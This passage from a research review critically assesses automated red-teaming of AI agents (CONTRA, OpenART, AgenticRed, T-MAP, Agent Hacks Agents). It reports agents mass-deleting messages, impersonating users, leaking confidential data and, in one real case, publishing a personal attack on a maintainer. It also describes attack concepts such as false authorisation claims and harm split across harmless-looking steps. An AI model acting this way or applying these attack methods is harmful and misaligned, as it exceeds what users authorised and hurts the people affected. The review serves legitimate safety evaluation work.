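A separate judge checked the successful configurations for direct instructions or adversarial tactics, and rated 91.8% of them benign. Nöther and colleagues report no human check of this rating, and their case studies suggest it is generous. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the case studies, and the researchers checked the facts.

The study of the skill for Slack, a workplace messaging service, covers eight target actions, seven of which succeeded. One was the mass deletion of messages. The search edited the Soul file to make tidiness a core value and discourage asking for confirmation, and it added a recurring clean-up to the Heartbeat file. A user could plausibly write something like either edit, but together they come close to telling the assistant to delete things without asking, and they work against the default rule on destructive commands. They arguably broke the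 requirement that the planner not override existing safeguards.

Another Slack action, impersonating the user in public channels, succeeded after two iterations with no configuration changes, so the configuration can't have been the cause. A control measuring how often an unmodified assistant performs the target actions would help, but the results don't include one.

Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, did use a control in a similar experiment. Their program, AutoElicit, tests agents that operate a real desktop system through its screen. It makes small changes to the user's request and leaves the configuration alone. For two of the agents, they ran every original task five times and kept only those that never led to harm. On operating-system tasks, up to ten rounds of rewording then led Claude 4.5 Haiku to do harm from 72.5% of the starting points.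 In a smaller test without this filter, the figure for the stronger Claude 4.5 Opus was 85%. So harm from innocent-looking inputs is not confined to small models or simulated tools.

Five clean runs are a fairly weak filter, since a task that goes wrong one time in five would pass about a third of the time. The automatic judge also overreported success. On the most severe operating-system cases, it counted harm from Opus for 93.3% of the starting points, while human reviewers confirmed 56.7%.

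### Scheduled tasks

CONTRA changed the Heartbeat file in 68.7% of its successful configurations. Nöther and colleagues conclude that scheduled tasks are more likely to end in harm than direct requests, because the assistant was reluctant to contact the user during a heartbeat. The explanation is plausible, but the percentage alone can't establish it. If the planner also changed the Heartbeat file in 68.7% of its failed attempts, scheduled tasks would be no riskier than requests. Comparing the two requires the success rate in each mode.

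In a similar real case from February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on a maintainer of Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, who had rejected its code. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces the maintainer's account. The agent ran largely on scheduled tasks, and its anonymous operator usually replied in five to ten words. The Soul file released by the operator encouraged strong opinions and pushing back, but had no instruction to attack anyone. The maintainer estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent.

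### Comparing configurations with attacks

Nöther and colleagues compared CONTRA with two familiar attacks, using the 100 most downloaded skills and 309 target actions. The first attack is a direct user request for the harmful action, and the second is a prompt injection that hides the request in a tool's output. The comparison also included two scanners that ClawHub uses to screen skills.

| Method | Skills affected or flagged | Actions elicited |
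|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal scan | 15% | – |
| OpenClaw Scan | 38% | – |
| Direct request | 3% | 1.3% |
| Prompt injection | 25% | 7.8% |
| CONTRA | 80% | 38.2% |

Nöther and colleagues conclude that a misconfigured agent "poses a substantially greater risk" than one under attack from outside. The numbers don't support this, because CONTRA probably had far more tries. It could test up to 125 configurations per action. They give no number of tries for the two attacks, and they describe no step that revises an attack after it fails.

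Extra tries could have a very large effect. If every failed search in the main experiment ran its full course, CONTRA tested about 145,000 configurations and succeeded 623 times, or roughly once per 230 configurations. If prompt injection had one try per action, it succeeded about once in 13 tries, which would make it much more effective per try. Six independent tries at that rate would succeed at least once about 39% of the time, although real tries are not independent because no injection works on some actions. Gray Swan's attacks on Fable 5.1 showed the same effect, with fewer than a tenth of attempts succeeding but at least one success in most scenarios. A fair comparison would give both methods the same budget and let each use the results of failed tries to choose the next ones.

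The 1.3% attack success rate for direct requests may also leave out harmful requests that the assistant obeyed, because the judge's instructions treat the user's first message as authorisation for whatever the task reasonably requires. If a user asks the assistant to delete every message and it obeys, the judge may well rate its conduct as safe, and the attempt then counts as a failed attack. Nöther and colleagues report that the assistant regularly refused, but they give no refusal rate. Benchmarks of direct harmful requests usually count obeying as a failure by the assistant, so their scores can't be compared with this one.

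In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions drawn from attack success rates rest on comparing unlike things. In this case, the methods differ in the number of tries, and the definition of success suits one method better than another.

### Why scanning the skill isn't enough

The results for the two scanners show only that scanning a skill's files can miss harm that also depends on the user's settings and the model. The scanners check those files for malicious content, and the Slack skill needs none for the assistant to delete a workspace's messages. Nöther and colleagues acknowledge that the scanners look for a different kind of problem.

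Using more scanners would not close this gap. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of scan on 67,453 ClawHub skills. VirusTotal combines the verdicts of about seventy antivirus engines, static analysis looks for risky patterns in code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector assesses a skill's instructions and the powers it requests. Of the skills flagged by at least one scan, 81.9% were flagged by only one. All three scans flagged 0.69% of all skills. The scans cover different risks, but none fully observes what an agent does when it runs the skill.

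The scanners are still useful for finding malicious skills. Koc and colleagues cite an audit by Koi Research that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, some of which stole passwords or opened a computer to remote control. CONTRA's 80% is not a better detection rate than the scanners' 15% and 38%, because a registry that blocked every skill that could be misused under some configuration would have to remove most of its popular ones, including the weather skill. To catch CONTRA's cases, a check would have to examine the skill alongside the user's own files, or run the assistant in a simulation whenever those files change.

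### One model family in every role

Gemma4-31b generated the target actions, planned the changes, acted as the assistant and judged the results. A smaller Gemma model edited the files and simulated the tools. Because the planner, assistant and judge were the same model, the planner may have been unusually good at predicting the assistant's behaviour, and the judge may have missed the same problems the assistant did.

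Tests with other assistants ease the first worry. Nöther and colleagues kept Gemma in the other roles and repeated the search on 25 skills and 77 actions:

| Assistant model | Actions elicited | Skills affected |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14b | 75.3% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 46.8% | 72% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | 45.5% | 76% |
| Gemma4-31b | 39.0% | 80% |
| GLM-4.7-flash | 32.5% | 72% |

The search worked about as well on the other models as on Gemma, except on Ministral, where it worked much better. With 77 actions, each figure has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the order of the other four means little. All five are fairly small open-weight models, so the results may not carry over to the strongest systems.

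*Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that language models acting as judges favor candidates from their own family. If that happened here, the Gemma judge was too lenient with the Gemma assistant and 39.2% is an underestimate. But the judge agreed with human annotators on 98.5% of 200 trajectories, half of them positive verdicts and half negative. Even if all three disagreements were false successes, only 3% of the positive verdicts would be wrong. Positive verdicts need a separate check in a search this long. A judge that wrongly reported success in one of every 230 harmless runs could have produced 623 false successes, and a check on randomly chosen runs would probably have missed the problem.

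### Simulated tools

The human annotators could confirm what happened in the simulation, but not whether real tools would have behaved the same way. Using a language model to imitate tools goes back to ToolEmu, a 2024 test of agents. Human evaluators judged that 68.8% of the failures it identified were real-world risks, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026).

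A simulator's realism depends heavily on the material it is given. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, simulated tools for coding agents and asked another model to tell real runs from simulated ones. When the simulator had no extra material, the model mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about chance, when the simulator also had the original run, the codebase, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. CONTRA's simulators work from the skill's description and the task, so their realism is probably closer to that of the simulator without extra material.

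Unrealistic tools could bias the results either way. A model that detects that the tools are fake might act more carefully, or less carefully because its actions seem to have no real consequences. Simulators can also produce errors that real tools wouldn't, and some of CONTRA's failures began when a tool call went wrong and the assistant tried to repair the damage. Real tools might have failed less often, or in ways that were easier to understand.

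### From existence to frequency

Let q(c) be the share of users who have configuration c, and f(c) the chance that it leads to harm in a given run. The average rate of harm is then

R = Σ q(c) × f(c), over all configurations c.

CONTRA searches for a configuration in which f(c) is above zero, and stops the first time one causes harm. It doesn't estimate f(c) or q(c), so R could be large or negligible. A longer search also makes it easier to show that at least one such configuration exists.

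f(c) is unknown, but even a low value could matter to anyone who has the configuration. If a successful configuration caused harm in only one run out of 230, the average for the configurations CONTRA tried, an agent with a heartbeat every half hour would still fail about every five days. AutoElicit offers some evidence that failures found by search do recur. It took 117 rewordings that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful and ran each three times on seven other agents. Depending on the agent, between 35.0% and 53.8% of the rewordings caused harm at least once, which implies an average rate of at least about 12% per run.

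Much less is known about q(c). The configurations come from a planner that knew the target action and searched for ways to cause it. Ordinary users don't write their files that way, and nobody has counted how many have both a Soul file that discourages confirmation and a recurring clean-up.

Researchers have methods for estimating f(c) when failures are rare. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that finding an input that causes a failure does not establish how often the failure occurs. They alter a model's weights so that the failure becomes common, sample outputs from the altered model, and then correct for the change. If p(y) is the original model's probability of producing output y, and q̃(y) is the altered model's, the estimate from n samples is

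μ = (1/n) × Σ Φ(yᵢ) × p(yᵢ)/q̃(yᵢ)

where Φ(y) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. An output that the altered model produces a thousand times too often counts for a thousandth as much. They tested this on events as rare as one in a billion, but on two small models and with the input held fixed. Here the input would be one configuration and one task, and an estimate for one configuration may not apply to a similar one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that rewording a harmful request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

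To estimate R, researchers need a sample of real use. Williams and colleagues took conversations from earlier ChatGPT deployments, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases, this method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. Its estimate of the rate itself could still be badly wrong. For GPT-5.4, it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations of the model using its browser as a calculator while pretending to search, and the real figure was 35.2.

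A similar study of OpenClaw would collect configuration folders from consenting users and run each one many times on ordinary tasks, including heartbeats. A failure so rare that it happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million, but a search like CONTRA could still find it.

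## OpenART: changing the environment around fifteen deployed agents

CONTRA searched one assistant's settings for problems that needed no attacker. *OpenART Arena* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests fifteen deployed agents against an attacker, running each agent on five models. Its search changes what the agent finds while it works, such as files, tools and stored memories, but not the user's request, the agent's code or the definition of harm. The attacks succeeded 85.0% of the time, though this attacker had far more access and feedback than most real ones would. The more useful result is that agents running the same model, and equally good at ordinary tasks, leaked private data at different rates.

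### From a harmless task to a test

Each OpenART scenario starts with a harmless task, such as combining support tickets, sales records and calendar entries into a weekly report. A workflow graph lists steps that would complete the task safely, but the agent can take others. The environment is a workspace of files and simulated services, with confidential files among the ordinary ones. A hidden safety contract lists the confidential files and exact strings in them, called markers, that must not appear in anything the agent publishes.

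The agent never sees the contract, and the task description doesn't mention the confidential files or tell the agent to leave anything out, so the agent has to recognise private material on its own. Every harm in OpenART is a leak of this kind, so the results don't cover harms such as deleting files or sending money.

A language model writes the scenarios, drawing on a collection of 589,742 tools, skills and MCP servers (programs that connect agents to outside services through a standard protocol). A scenario enters the test set only if it loads correctly and its evaluator distinguishes a safe result from a leak. The 10,513 scenarios that passed cover 50 areas of work, from banking to public health. Human reviewers checked a sample of the evaluators and found 99.3% of them correct.

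The scenarios need a median of 97 tool calls, compared with 15 in DTap, an earlier test set. This length is deliberate, as the instructions for the model that writes the scenarios suggest 60 to 100 calls, with a target of about 90.

To run one scenario on many agents, Chen and colleagues wrote an adapter for each agent. Each adapter starts its agent unmodified and puts the scenario's material where that agent expects it, for example in an instruction file with the right name. The task, contract and evaluator stay the same, so a difference between two agents can't come from different test questions.

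### How the search learns

The search method is called the Evolutionary Markov Hypergraph Attack. In each round, an attacking model proposes changes to the environment, and the adapter discards any that the agent's interface doesn't allow. The agent then does the same task in the changed environment. The evaluator scores the result, and the attacking model uses the score to plan the next round.

Some changes work only in combination. A new reporting rule may have no effect until a template refers to it. The program therefore draws a graph showing which subgoals each change requires and which it achieves, and picks a path through the graph. It keeps a value Q for each possible next change, and updates that value after the round:

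Q(q, e) ← (1 − α) × Q(q, e) + α × [r + γ × V(q′)]

Here q is the set of subgoals reached so far, e is the change, and q′ is the set of subgoals reached after it. The reward r is this change's share of any improvement on the best score so far. V(q′) is a smoothed maximum of the values of the changes available next, so an early change gains value if it leads to good later ones. The learning rate α sets how quickly new evidence replaces old values, and γ sets how much later gains count.

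Suppose a path of three changes raises the best score from 0.4 to 0.7 and the program splits the credit equally, so r = 0.1 for each. If one of the changes had a value of 0.2, V(q′) is 0.4, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, its new value is

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.33

The program is then more likely to choose that change when it reaches the same subgoals. It also keeps an archive of the best attack of each type, much as *T-MAP* does, and builds new graphs from the archived ones.

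The search maximizes the highest score across K rounds, so one success is enough. Chen and colleagues don't give K or name the attacking model, so the success rate per try is unknown.

### One model in different agents

The attack success rate (ASR) was 59.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, 87.9% for GLM-5.2, 88.5% for GPT-5.5, 94.6% for Qwen-3.7-Max and 94.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Opus 4.8 also completed the most tasks in the original, unattacked scenarios (96.2%), so an inability to do the tasks doesn't explain its lower ASR.

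The table shows eight of the fifteen agents on two of the models. Completion is the percentage of original tasks finished.

| Agent | GPT-5.5 completion | GPT-5.5 ASR | Opus 4.8 completion | Opus 4.8 ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 95.3 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 62.5 |
| Claude Code | 93.8 | 93.6 | 97.8 | 64.6 |
| Hermes | 95.5 | 91.5 | 98.6 | 59.1 |
| Nanobot | 88.2 | 91.3 | 93.4 | 61.7 |
| Codex | 92.0 | 85.8 | 96.2 | 58.4 |
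| OpenClaw | 95.2 | 85.6 | 98.8 | 52.5 |
| Goose | 89.0 | 83.7 | 94.2 | 54.8 |
| Aider | 75.5 | 61.2 | 81.7 | 38.2 |

OpenCode and OpenClaw are the best pair to compare because they completed almost the same share of tasks and their adapters let the attacker change the same seven kinds of content. Yet OpenCode's ASR was 14.4 points higher on GPT-5.5 and 10 points higher on Opus 4.8. Something in the agents themselves probably caused this gap, though the results don't show what it was.

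Aider had the lowest ASR on every model, but it also completed the fewest tasks. Chen and colleagues caution against interpreting its ASR without considering its low task completion.

### The agent's share of the variation

Chen and colleagues also estimate how much of the variation in ASR goes with the model and how much with the agent. They work from the 75 average rates, one for each pairing, and in effect split each into parts:

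ASR(agent, model) = overall average + agent effect + model effect + remainder

The model effects account for 73.6% of the variation among the 75 averages, and the agent effects for 25.2%. Individual runs vary much more than these averages. If every pairing had the same number of runs, the published rates would imply that the model explains about 14% of the variation in whether a single run leaks, and the agent about 5%.

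Most of the agent share comes from Aider. Without it, the share falls to about 6.5%. Eleven of the remaining fourteen agents have average ASRs between 87.1% and 90.3%, while Codex, Goose and OpenClaw have 82.0%, 79.8% and 79.1%.

A second calculation allows for differences in capability. The model and completion rate together explain 91.3% of the variation in ASR, and adding the agent's identity raises this by 7.6 points to 98.9%. Distinguishing fifteen agents takes fourteen extra variables, which would add only about 1.8 points on average if they were arbitrary. The link between agent and ASR is therefore probably real, though modest once Aider's low completion rate is taken into account. *Safety Under Scaffolding* found a scaffold share of just 0.5% on ordinary benchmarks, which are a different kind of test.

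### The safer agent changes with the attack

Other tests also find that a model's vulnerability depends on the agent it runs in, but their results differ on which agents are safer. In OpenART, OpenClaw had a lower ASR than Hermes and Nanobot on all five models. When Bai and colleagues compared the same three agents, OpenClaw had the highest ASR for three of the four models that ran on all of them. Like OpenART, *ClawSafety* (2026) found a lower ASR for OpenClaw (40.0%) than for Nanobot (48.6%) when both ran Claude Sonnet 4.6.

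The two tests can give very different results for the same pairing. GLM-5.2 on Nanobot had an ASR of 12.6% in Bai and colleagues' test and 92.1% in OpenART. Bai and colleagues' attacker prepares the hostile material in advance and doesn't revise it, whereas OpenART's attacker can rewrite many files and try again. The definitions of harm also differ, and the agent versions may too.

A controlled experiment in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) suggests why the order can reverse. It ran the same model on an identical code repository in two coding agents, Claude Code and Copilot CLI. Claude Code did better against one attack because it pauses for a check before running a command, while Copilot CLI did better against another because its built-in prompt includes more about security. Each safeguard helps only with some attacks, so an agent's average depends on the mix of attacks in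 the test.

Results for Codex and Claude Code are more consistent. Codex had a lower ASR than Claude Code on all five models in OpenART, including Anthropic's own. *HarnessSafe*, which tests whether planted content survives in storage and causes harm later, found an ASR for GPT-5.6-Sol of 4.0% in Codex and 16.9% in Claude Code. Its score out of 100, which is higher when an attack stops earlier, was 62.3 in Codex and 39.4 in Claude Code. *AgentHazard* (2026) also found substantial differences between agents running the same model.

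### Which changes mattered

Chen and colleagues tested parts of the search separately on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with the same attack budget for each test. The full search reached 94.7%, while a search that changed only instruction files reached 81.6%. They conclude that coordinated changes across the environment work better than changes of one kind.

However, most of that gap comes from changing files in the workspace. A search that changed only those files reached 92.5%, and coordinating all the kinds of change added just 2.2 points. Changing only tools gave 71.4%, and changing only MCP servers gave 73.1%. The learning methods also made a fairly small difference. The ASR fell by 3.9 points without the archive and by 2.6 points when the program stopped sharing credit among the changes on a path.

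Task length mattered more. On GPT-5.5, the full search beat the instruction-only search by 1.8 to 2.7 points in the simplest scenarios and by 17.2 to 17.6 points in those with the most tool calls or the longest chains of dependent steps. The gap grew steadily with complexity, which makes this result stronger than the 2.2-point difference. A benchmark of short tasks could therefore miss much of what an attacker gains by changing parts of the environment other than the instructions.

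### Harm that arrives late

An agent can read changed content early in a task and do nothing unsafe until much later. Across 10,000 successful attacks, the median gap between first reading changed content and the first unsafe act was 37 actions, and half the gaps were between 20 and 66. Agents typically read the changed content 23% of the way through the task and leaked data 64% of the way through.

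Part of this delay is built into the tasks. The agent gathers and checks information before it writes and publishes a report, and a leak can occur only once it starts producing output. The count also begins with the first changed item the agent reads, which may not be the one that caused the leak.

*HarnessSafe* provides better evidence that early content causes later harm, because it removed one link in the chain at a time. It ran 279 matched cases on Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. The ASR was 25.8% with the whole chain in place, 0.4% when the original content was harmless, 2.5% when the content did not persist, and 1.8% when it was cleaned from storage before the later task.

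An agent that identifies a danger early may still cause the harm, so its warnings are a misleading sign of safety. In one OpenART case, GPT-5.5 wrote that it would leave out credentials and unnecessary bank details. A finance template then listed several private fields as required, and the agent filled them all in without asking whether they belonged in the report. Bai and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. GLM-5.2 on OpenClaw identified a specific risk in 92.2% of runs, and the attack succeeded in 54.7%, so both happened in at least 46.9% of runs.

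### What the attacker could do

OpenART's attacker could change five to seven kinds of content, depending on the agent. All fifteen agents exposed workspace files, instruction files, tools and MCP servers, and some also exposed skills, recent conversation, the current plan or long-term memory. An attacker who can only email the user has far less access. In *ClawSafety*, attacks through skill files succeeded 69.4% of the time on average, compared with 60.5% through email and 38.4% through web pages.

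The attacker also received feedback based on an evaluator with an exact definition of what counts as private. Real attackers may never learn whether an attempt worked or how close it came. The 85.0% figure is best read as the result of a stress test against an attacker with broad write access and a scoring service, not as the chance that an ordinary attack succeeds.

Chen and colleagues report how often agents completed the original tasks, with no attack, but not how often they leaked data while doing so. Some leaks seem likely even without an attack, because the workspaces contain confidential files and the tasks don't say to avoid them. But the case studies include runs that were safe at first and leaked after the environment changed, so the attack mattered in those cases.

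### Markers and a judge that is also a target

An attack counts only if both the scenario's evaluator and a judge, GLM-5.2, confirm it. Searching for exact markers is reliable in a narrow sense, but it can miss a leak that is worded differently. In one case study, GPT-5.5 summarised sensitive information in its first run without copying a marker, and the run counted as safe.

The method can also exaggerate harm. In another case, Opus 4.8 dropped suspicious text from ordinary records but copied similar text from the footer of a report template into public reports. The altered template seems to have already contained the protected text. Publishing it is still a mistake, but an attacker who can put protected text into a template doesn't need the agent to find it.

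GLM-5.2, the judge, was also one of the five target models, so it may have judged its own runs too leniently. The effect is limited because the marker check must also confirm each success, so the judge can remove successes but can't add them. If it was too lenient, its 87.9% attack success rate is too low. Chen and colleagues report no human check of the judge's verdicts.

### When a safer scaffold just searches more

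Chen and colleagues adjust for differences in task completion, but not for how many files each agent reads or how many actions it takes. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such differences can matter. They tested web-search agents, using 17 models and 300 harmless questions. For each question, their program added one unreliable page, written by a language model, to the real results of the agent's first search. An attack succeeded if the answer contained the intended harm, such as misinformation or a hidden advertisement.

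With GPT-4.1-mini, the ASR depended heavily on the scaffold. It was 90.5% for a simple workflow that searches once with the user's exact words, 77.8% for a tool-calling scaffold that lets the model choose up to three searches, and 57.4% for a deep-research scaffold that divides the question into parts and reviews its findings before deciding whether to search again. The absolute rates are high partly because Dong and colleagues kept only questions on which a small model, Qwen3-8B, had failed.

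The deep-research scaffold looks safer by design, but it tends to search more. Dong and colleagues therefore gave both scaffolds the same limit on searches. In one version the agent could stop early, and in the other it had to use every search it was allowed.

| ASR (%) with a limit of | 3 searches | 6 searches | 9 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, free to stop | 74.6 | 74.0 | 74.3 |
| Deep research, free to stop | 63.2 | 58.3 | 57.0 |
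| Tool calling, full allowance | 49.9 | 43.7 | 36.7 |
| Deep research, full allowance | 59.4 | 56.4 | 46.2 |

Deep research was safer than tool calling by 11 to 17 points when the agents could stop early, but tool calling was safer by 9 to 13 points when both had to use every search. Raising the search limit did not help the tool-calling agent when it could stop early, because it often stopped after too few searches. Much of deep research's apparent advantage therefore came from searching more, and a developer could get the same benefit by making the simpler tool-calling scaffold search again.

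The exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain. The tool-calling setup, apparently unchanged, scored 77.8%, 74.6% and 66.6% in different experiments, perhaps because live search results change. But the two scaffolds ranked in the same order at all three limits, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance.

The test also favours agents that search more, because only the first search returns a planted page. With five results per search, that page is one of 16 after three searches and one of 46 after nine. Dong and colleagues chose this rule to give agents a chance to correct themselves. They found that the ASR rose when they planted the page in the third search instead. Real searches can return bad pages at any point. In a separate sample of 8,933 top search results, a language model flagged 4.3% as probable content farms, which publish low-quality articles to attract search traffic. At that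 rate, nine searches would return about two such pages, so extra searching may protect real users less than it protected agents in the test.

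## AgenticRed and Agent Hacks Agents: automating the attacker's own design

OpenART's attacking program chose what to change in the environment, but people designed the search it followed. Other systems automate part of that design work. AgenticRed (January 2026) evolves the attacking program itself. Agent Hacks Agents, from later in 2026, has an AI agent propose an explanation for a weakness, test it, and keep it only if several tests support it. On unseen tasks, attacks based on these explanations succeeded 47.0% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the best of five rival methods. Simply replaying published attacks succeeded 37.0% of the time, more than any of the five rivals. In the same experiments, one red-teaming search did well on its practice tasks but much worse on new ones.

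### Evolving the attacking program

AgenticRed uses much the same method as AgentBreeder, but to build attackers. GPT-5 writes complete red-teaming systems in code, and each system writes prompts meant to get harmful answers from a base model. The search optimizes only the attack success rate (ASR), so the systems don't also have to stay useful.

A run of AgenticRed lasts ten generations. In each generation, GPT-5 writes three systems and fixes any errors from a trial run. AgenticRed tries each system on 16 harmful requests from the training part of HarmBench and tests the best of the three on 50. It then adds that system and its score to an archive, which GPT-5 builds on in the next generation.

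On held-out HarmBench requests, the best systems succeeded 96% of the time against Llama-2-7B, 98% against Llama-3-8B and 100% against Qwen3-8B. These are small, old models, but the system evolved against Llama-2-7B also worked on stronger ones without further tuning. Its success rate was 100% on GPT-5.1, 88% on GPT-5.2, 60% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 48% on Claude Haiku 4.5. X-Teaming, an earlier method that attacks over several turns of conversation, did slightly worse on GPT-5.1 (95.5%) and better on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (67.9%).

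These scores measure success over repeated attempts. The evolved system needed about 94 queries per success on GPT-5.1 and 957 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The judge also makes mistakes. Five people reviewed 200 responses, and their majority verdict agreed with 91% of the successes the judge had counted. If that rate held everywhere, a reported success rate of 100% would mean a true rate of about 91%.

AgenticRed's developers report that its designs became too similar. In the run against Llama-2-7B, attack templates and evolutionary operators each appeared in all ten generations, and a technique for suppressing refusals appeared in eight. They suspect that GPT-5 defaults to ideas from published research in its training data. Rewarding novelty kept the prompts varied, but similar programs can still produce varied prompts.

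The search also relied heavily on human designs. When the developers removed the strongest hand-built attack from the starting archive, progress stopped after the second generation. The general-purpose scaffolds that seeded AgentBreeder had attack success rates of only 0% to 6% because they could not query the target or the judge.

### Learning from what the agent did

*T-MAP* evolves prompts with a fixed procedure, but its target is an agent and it learns from the agent's trajectories. Its archive has 64 cells (eight kinds of harm by eight styles of attack). To write a new prompt, the program picks one cell with a strong attack and another to improve. A language model reads both trajectories and works out why the first attack succeeded and the second fell short.

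The program also keeps a graph of tool calls that records how often each step from one tool to the next succeeded or failed, and why. This helps it avoid plans that the agent would accept but could not carry out.

A judge sorts each trajectory into one of four levels: refused, failed with an error, partly harmful or fully harmful. With GPT-5-mini as the target and five sets of tools, 57.8% of T-MAP's final prompts produced fully harmful trajectories, compared with 32.5% for an evolutionary search that ignored trajectories. The agent refused only 23.1% of the simpler search's prompts, but another 44% ended in an error or partial harm, compared with 30% for T-MAP. In a separate test, removing the graph reduced T-MAP's rate of full harm from 58.4% to 45.7% and nearly doubled errors.

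The 57.8% figure is for the best prompt in each cell after 300 tries per set of tools. The same judge chose the prompts and scored them, although its ratings correlated fairly well with those of human annotators (0.83). The figure doesn't measure how well the prompts would work on a new task.

### Explanations instead of stored attacks

T-MAP stores prompts, and AgenticRed stores programs. If a stored attack stops working after an update, the tester can't tell whether the weakness is gone or a different attack could still exploit it. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) therefore stores "vulnerability concepts", which record why an attack works, what condition makes it possible and what observation would refute the explanation.

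For example, several routine edits to a software project might together remove a security check, though each looks harmless. The attack depends on the agent judging each edit separately, so the concept implies that it will fail if a later version of the agent also checks the edits' combined effect.

The program, AHA, searches for concepts in rounds:

1. A researcher model picks a practice task and chooses an aim: find a new weakness, develop one that has already worked, try one on a different kind of task, or retest a doubtful one.
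2. A second model writes the explanation, the behaviour it predicts and the observation that would refute it.
3. A third model writes an attack to test the explanation.
4. The agent runs in a fresh container, and the benchmark's own judge decides whether harm occurred.
5. A fourth model compares the trajectory with the explanation and labels the explanation confirmed, falsified or inconclusive.

The explanation comes before the attack, so the program can't invent one after a success. An attack that succeeds for some other reason doesn't count as a confirmation. Every ten rounds, a critic with no memory of the earlier discussion checks the work for reused templates, successes that merely exploit the judge, neglected kinds of harm, and explanations too vague to test.

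Let C be the number of confirmations and F the number of falsifications. AHA keeps a concept if

C ≥ 3,
(C + 1) / (C + F + 2) ≥ 0.6,
and the judge recorded harm in at least one confirmation.

A concept with three confirmations and one falsification scores 4/6 = 0.67 and passes the 0.6 threshold. With two falsifications it scores 4/7 = 0.57 and fails, but a fourth confirmation would raise it to 5/8 = 0.63. The rule also needs the minimum of three because a single lucky success would score 2/3 and pass.

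Across 18 settings, AHA kept 117 concepts and recorded 269 rejected explanations. The most common concepts involved false claims of authorisation (29), harm split across innocent-looking steps (23) and a harmless stated purpose for a harmful act (19). The kept concepts had 574 confirmations and 85 falsifications, but the promotion rule guarantees roughly this kind of ratio. The same underlying model also writes the explanations and decides whether the trajectories confirm them, so the unseen tasks are a much better test.

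Other recent systems also store more than successful attacks. *RedEvoAgent* (2026) keeps a written guide to attack strategies and tools, which it revises with experience. *ASPIRE* (2026) keeps a graph of possible paths to harm, with the evidence for and against each.

### Three test sets and one attempt

Mao and colleagues used three sets of tasks. *AgentHazard* has 2,653 items, each of which breaks a harmful goal into steps that look legitimate on their own. The attacker is the user, who sends the steps as a series of messages, and a judge model reads the whole trajectory. Here too, the safer scaffold depends on the model. Kimi K2 had an ASR of 71.1% in OpenClaw and 24.6% in Claude Code, while its successor, Kimi K2.5, had 50.0% in OpenClaw and 78.3% in Claude Code.

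*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combines 60 user tasks with 28 attack goals to make 560 prompt injection cases. The tasks involve shopping, GitHub and daily life. Each one requires the agent to follow a helpful instruction it finds along the way, so an agent that avoids attacks by ignoring every instruction in outside content can't complete the tasks.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, simulated more than 50 services, such as Gmail and PayPal, with 3,876 attack tasks. DTap's judges check the state of the service, for instance whether a payment went through. This matters because some agents carried out the harmful action first and refused afterwards. Mao and colleagues used 481 of the tasks.

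AHA searched on most of the tasks and held out 90 from AgentHazard, 56 from AgentDyn and 98 from DTap. After the search, Mao and colleagues froze the concepts. For each held-out task, a model read the task description, picked one concept and wrote one attack, without retries or feedback. They repeated this for three models (MiniMax M2.7, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) in two scaffolds (Claude Code and Codex) on the three test sets, for a total of 18 settings.

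The rival methods also had one attempt per task, using what they had kept from their own searches. AutoRISE kept an attack program, T-MAP kept its archive of prompts, and IterInject kept a collection of attacks refined through feedback. The table gives the average ASR over the six pairings of model and scaffold. The last row gives the ASR for the attacks published with each test set, replayed unchanged.

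| Method | AgentHazard | AgentDyn | DTap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 76.1 | 22.6 | 42.2 | 47.0 |
| AutoRISE | 54.1 | 6.3 | 38.1 | 32.8 |
| IterInject | 57.8 | 5.4 | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| T-MAP | 60.2 | 3.3 | 32.1 | 31.9 |
| Published attacks | 60.0 | 8.0 | 42.9 | 37.0 |

The other two methods compared, AutoDAN-Turbo and ReNeLLM, averaged 30.2% and 24.2%. AHA's lead on AgentDyn is especially useful evidence because success there is judged by a fixed check on the final state, so the lead can't have come from attacks that merely score well with a language-model judge.

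### How fair was the comparison?

AHA's researcher ran on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, while four of the five rival methods used Qwen-3.7-Max to write attacks during their searches. AutoRISE, the best rival method, ran on the same models as AHA, so a better attacker model can't explain the headline 14.2-point gap.

It does explain part of AHA's lead over the others. Mao and colleagues reran AHA with Qwen-3.7-Max, but only against DeepSeek V4 Pro in Claude Code. Its ASR on AgentHazard fell from 85.6% to 70.0%, tying with IterInject. On DTap it fell from 59.2% to 53.1%, one point above the best of the four. AHA kept a large lead only on AgentDyn, with 33.9% against 23.2%.

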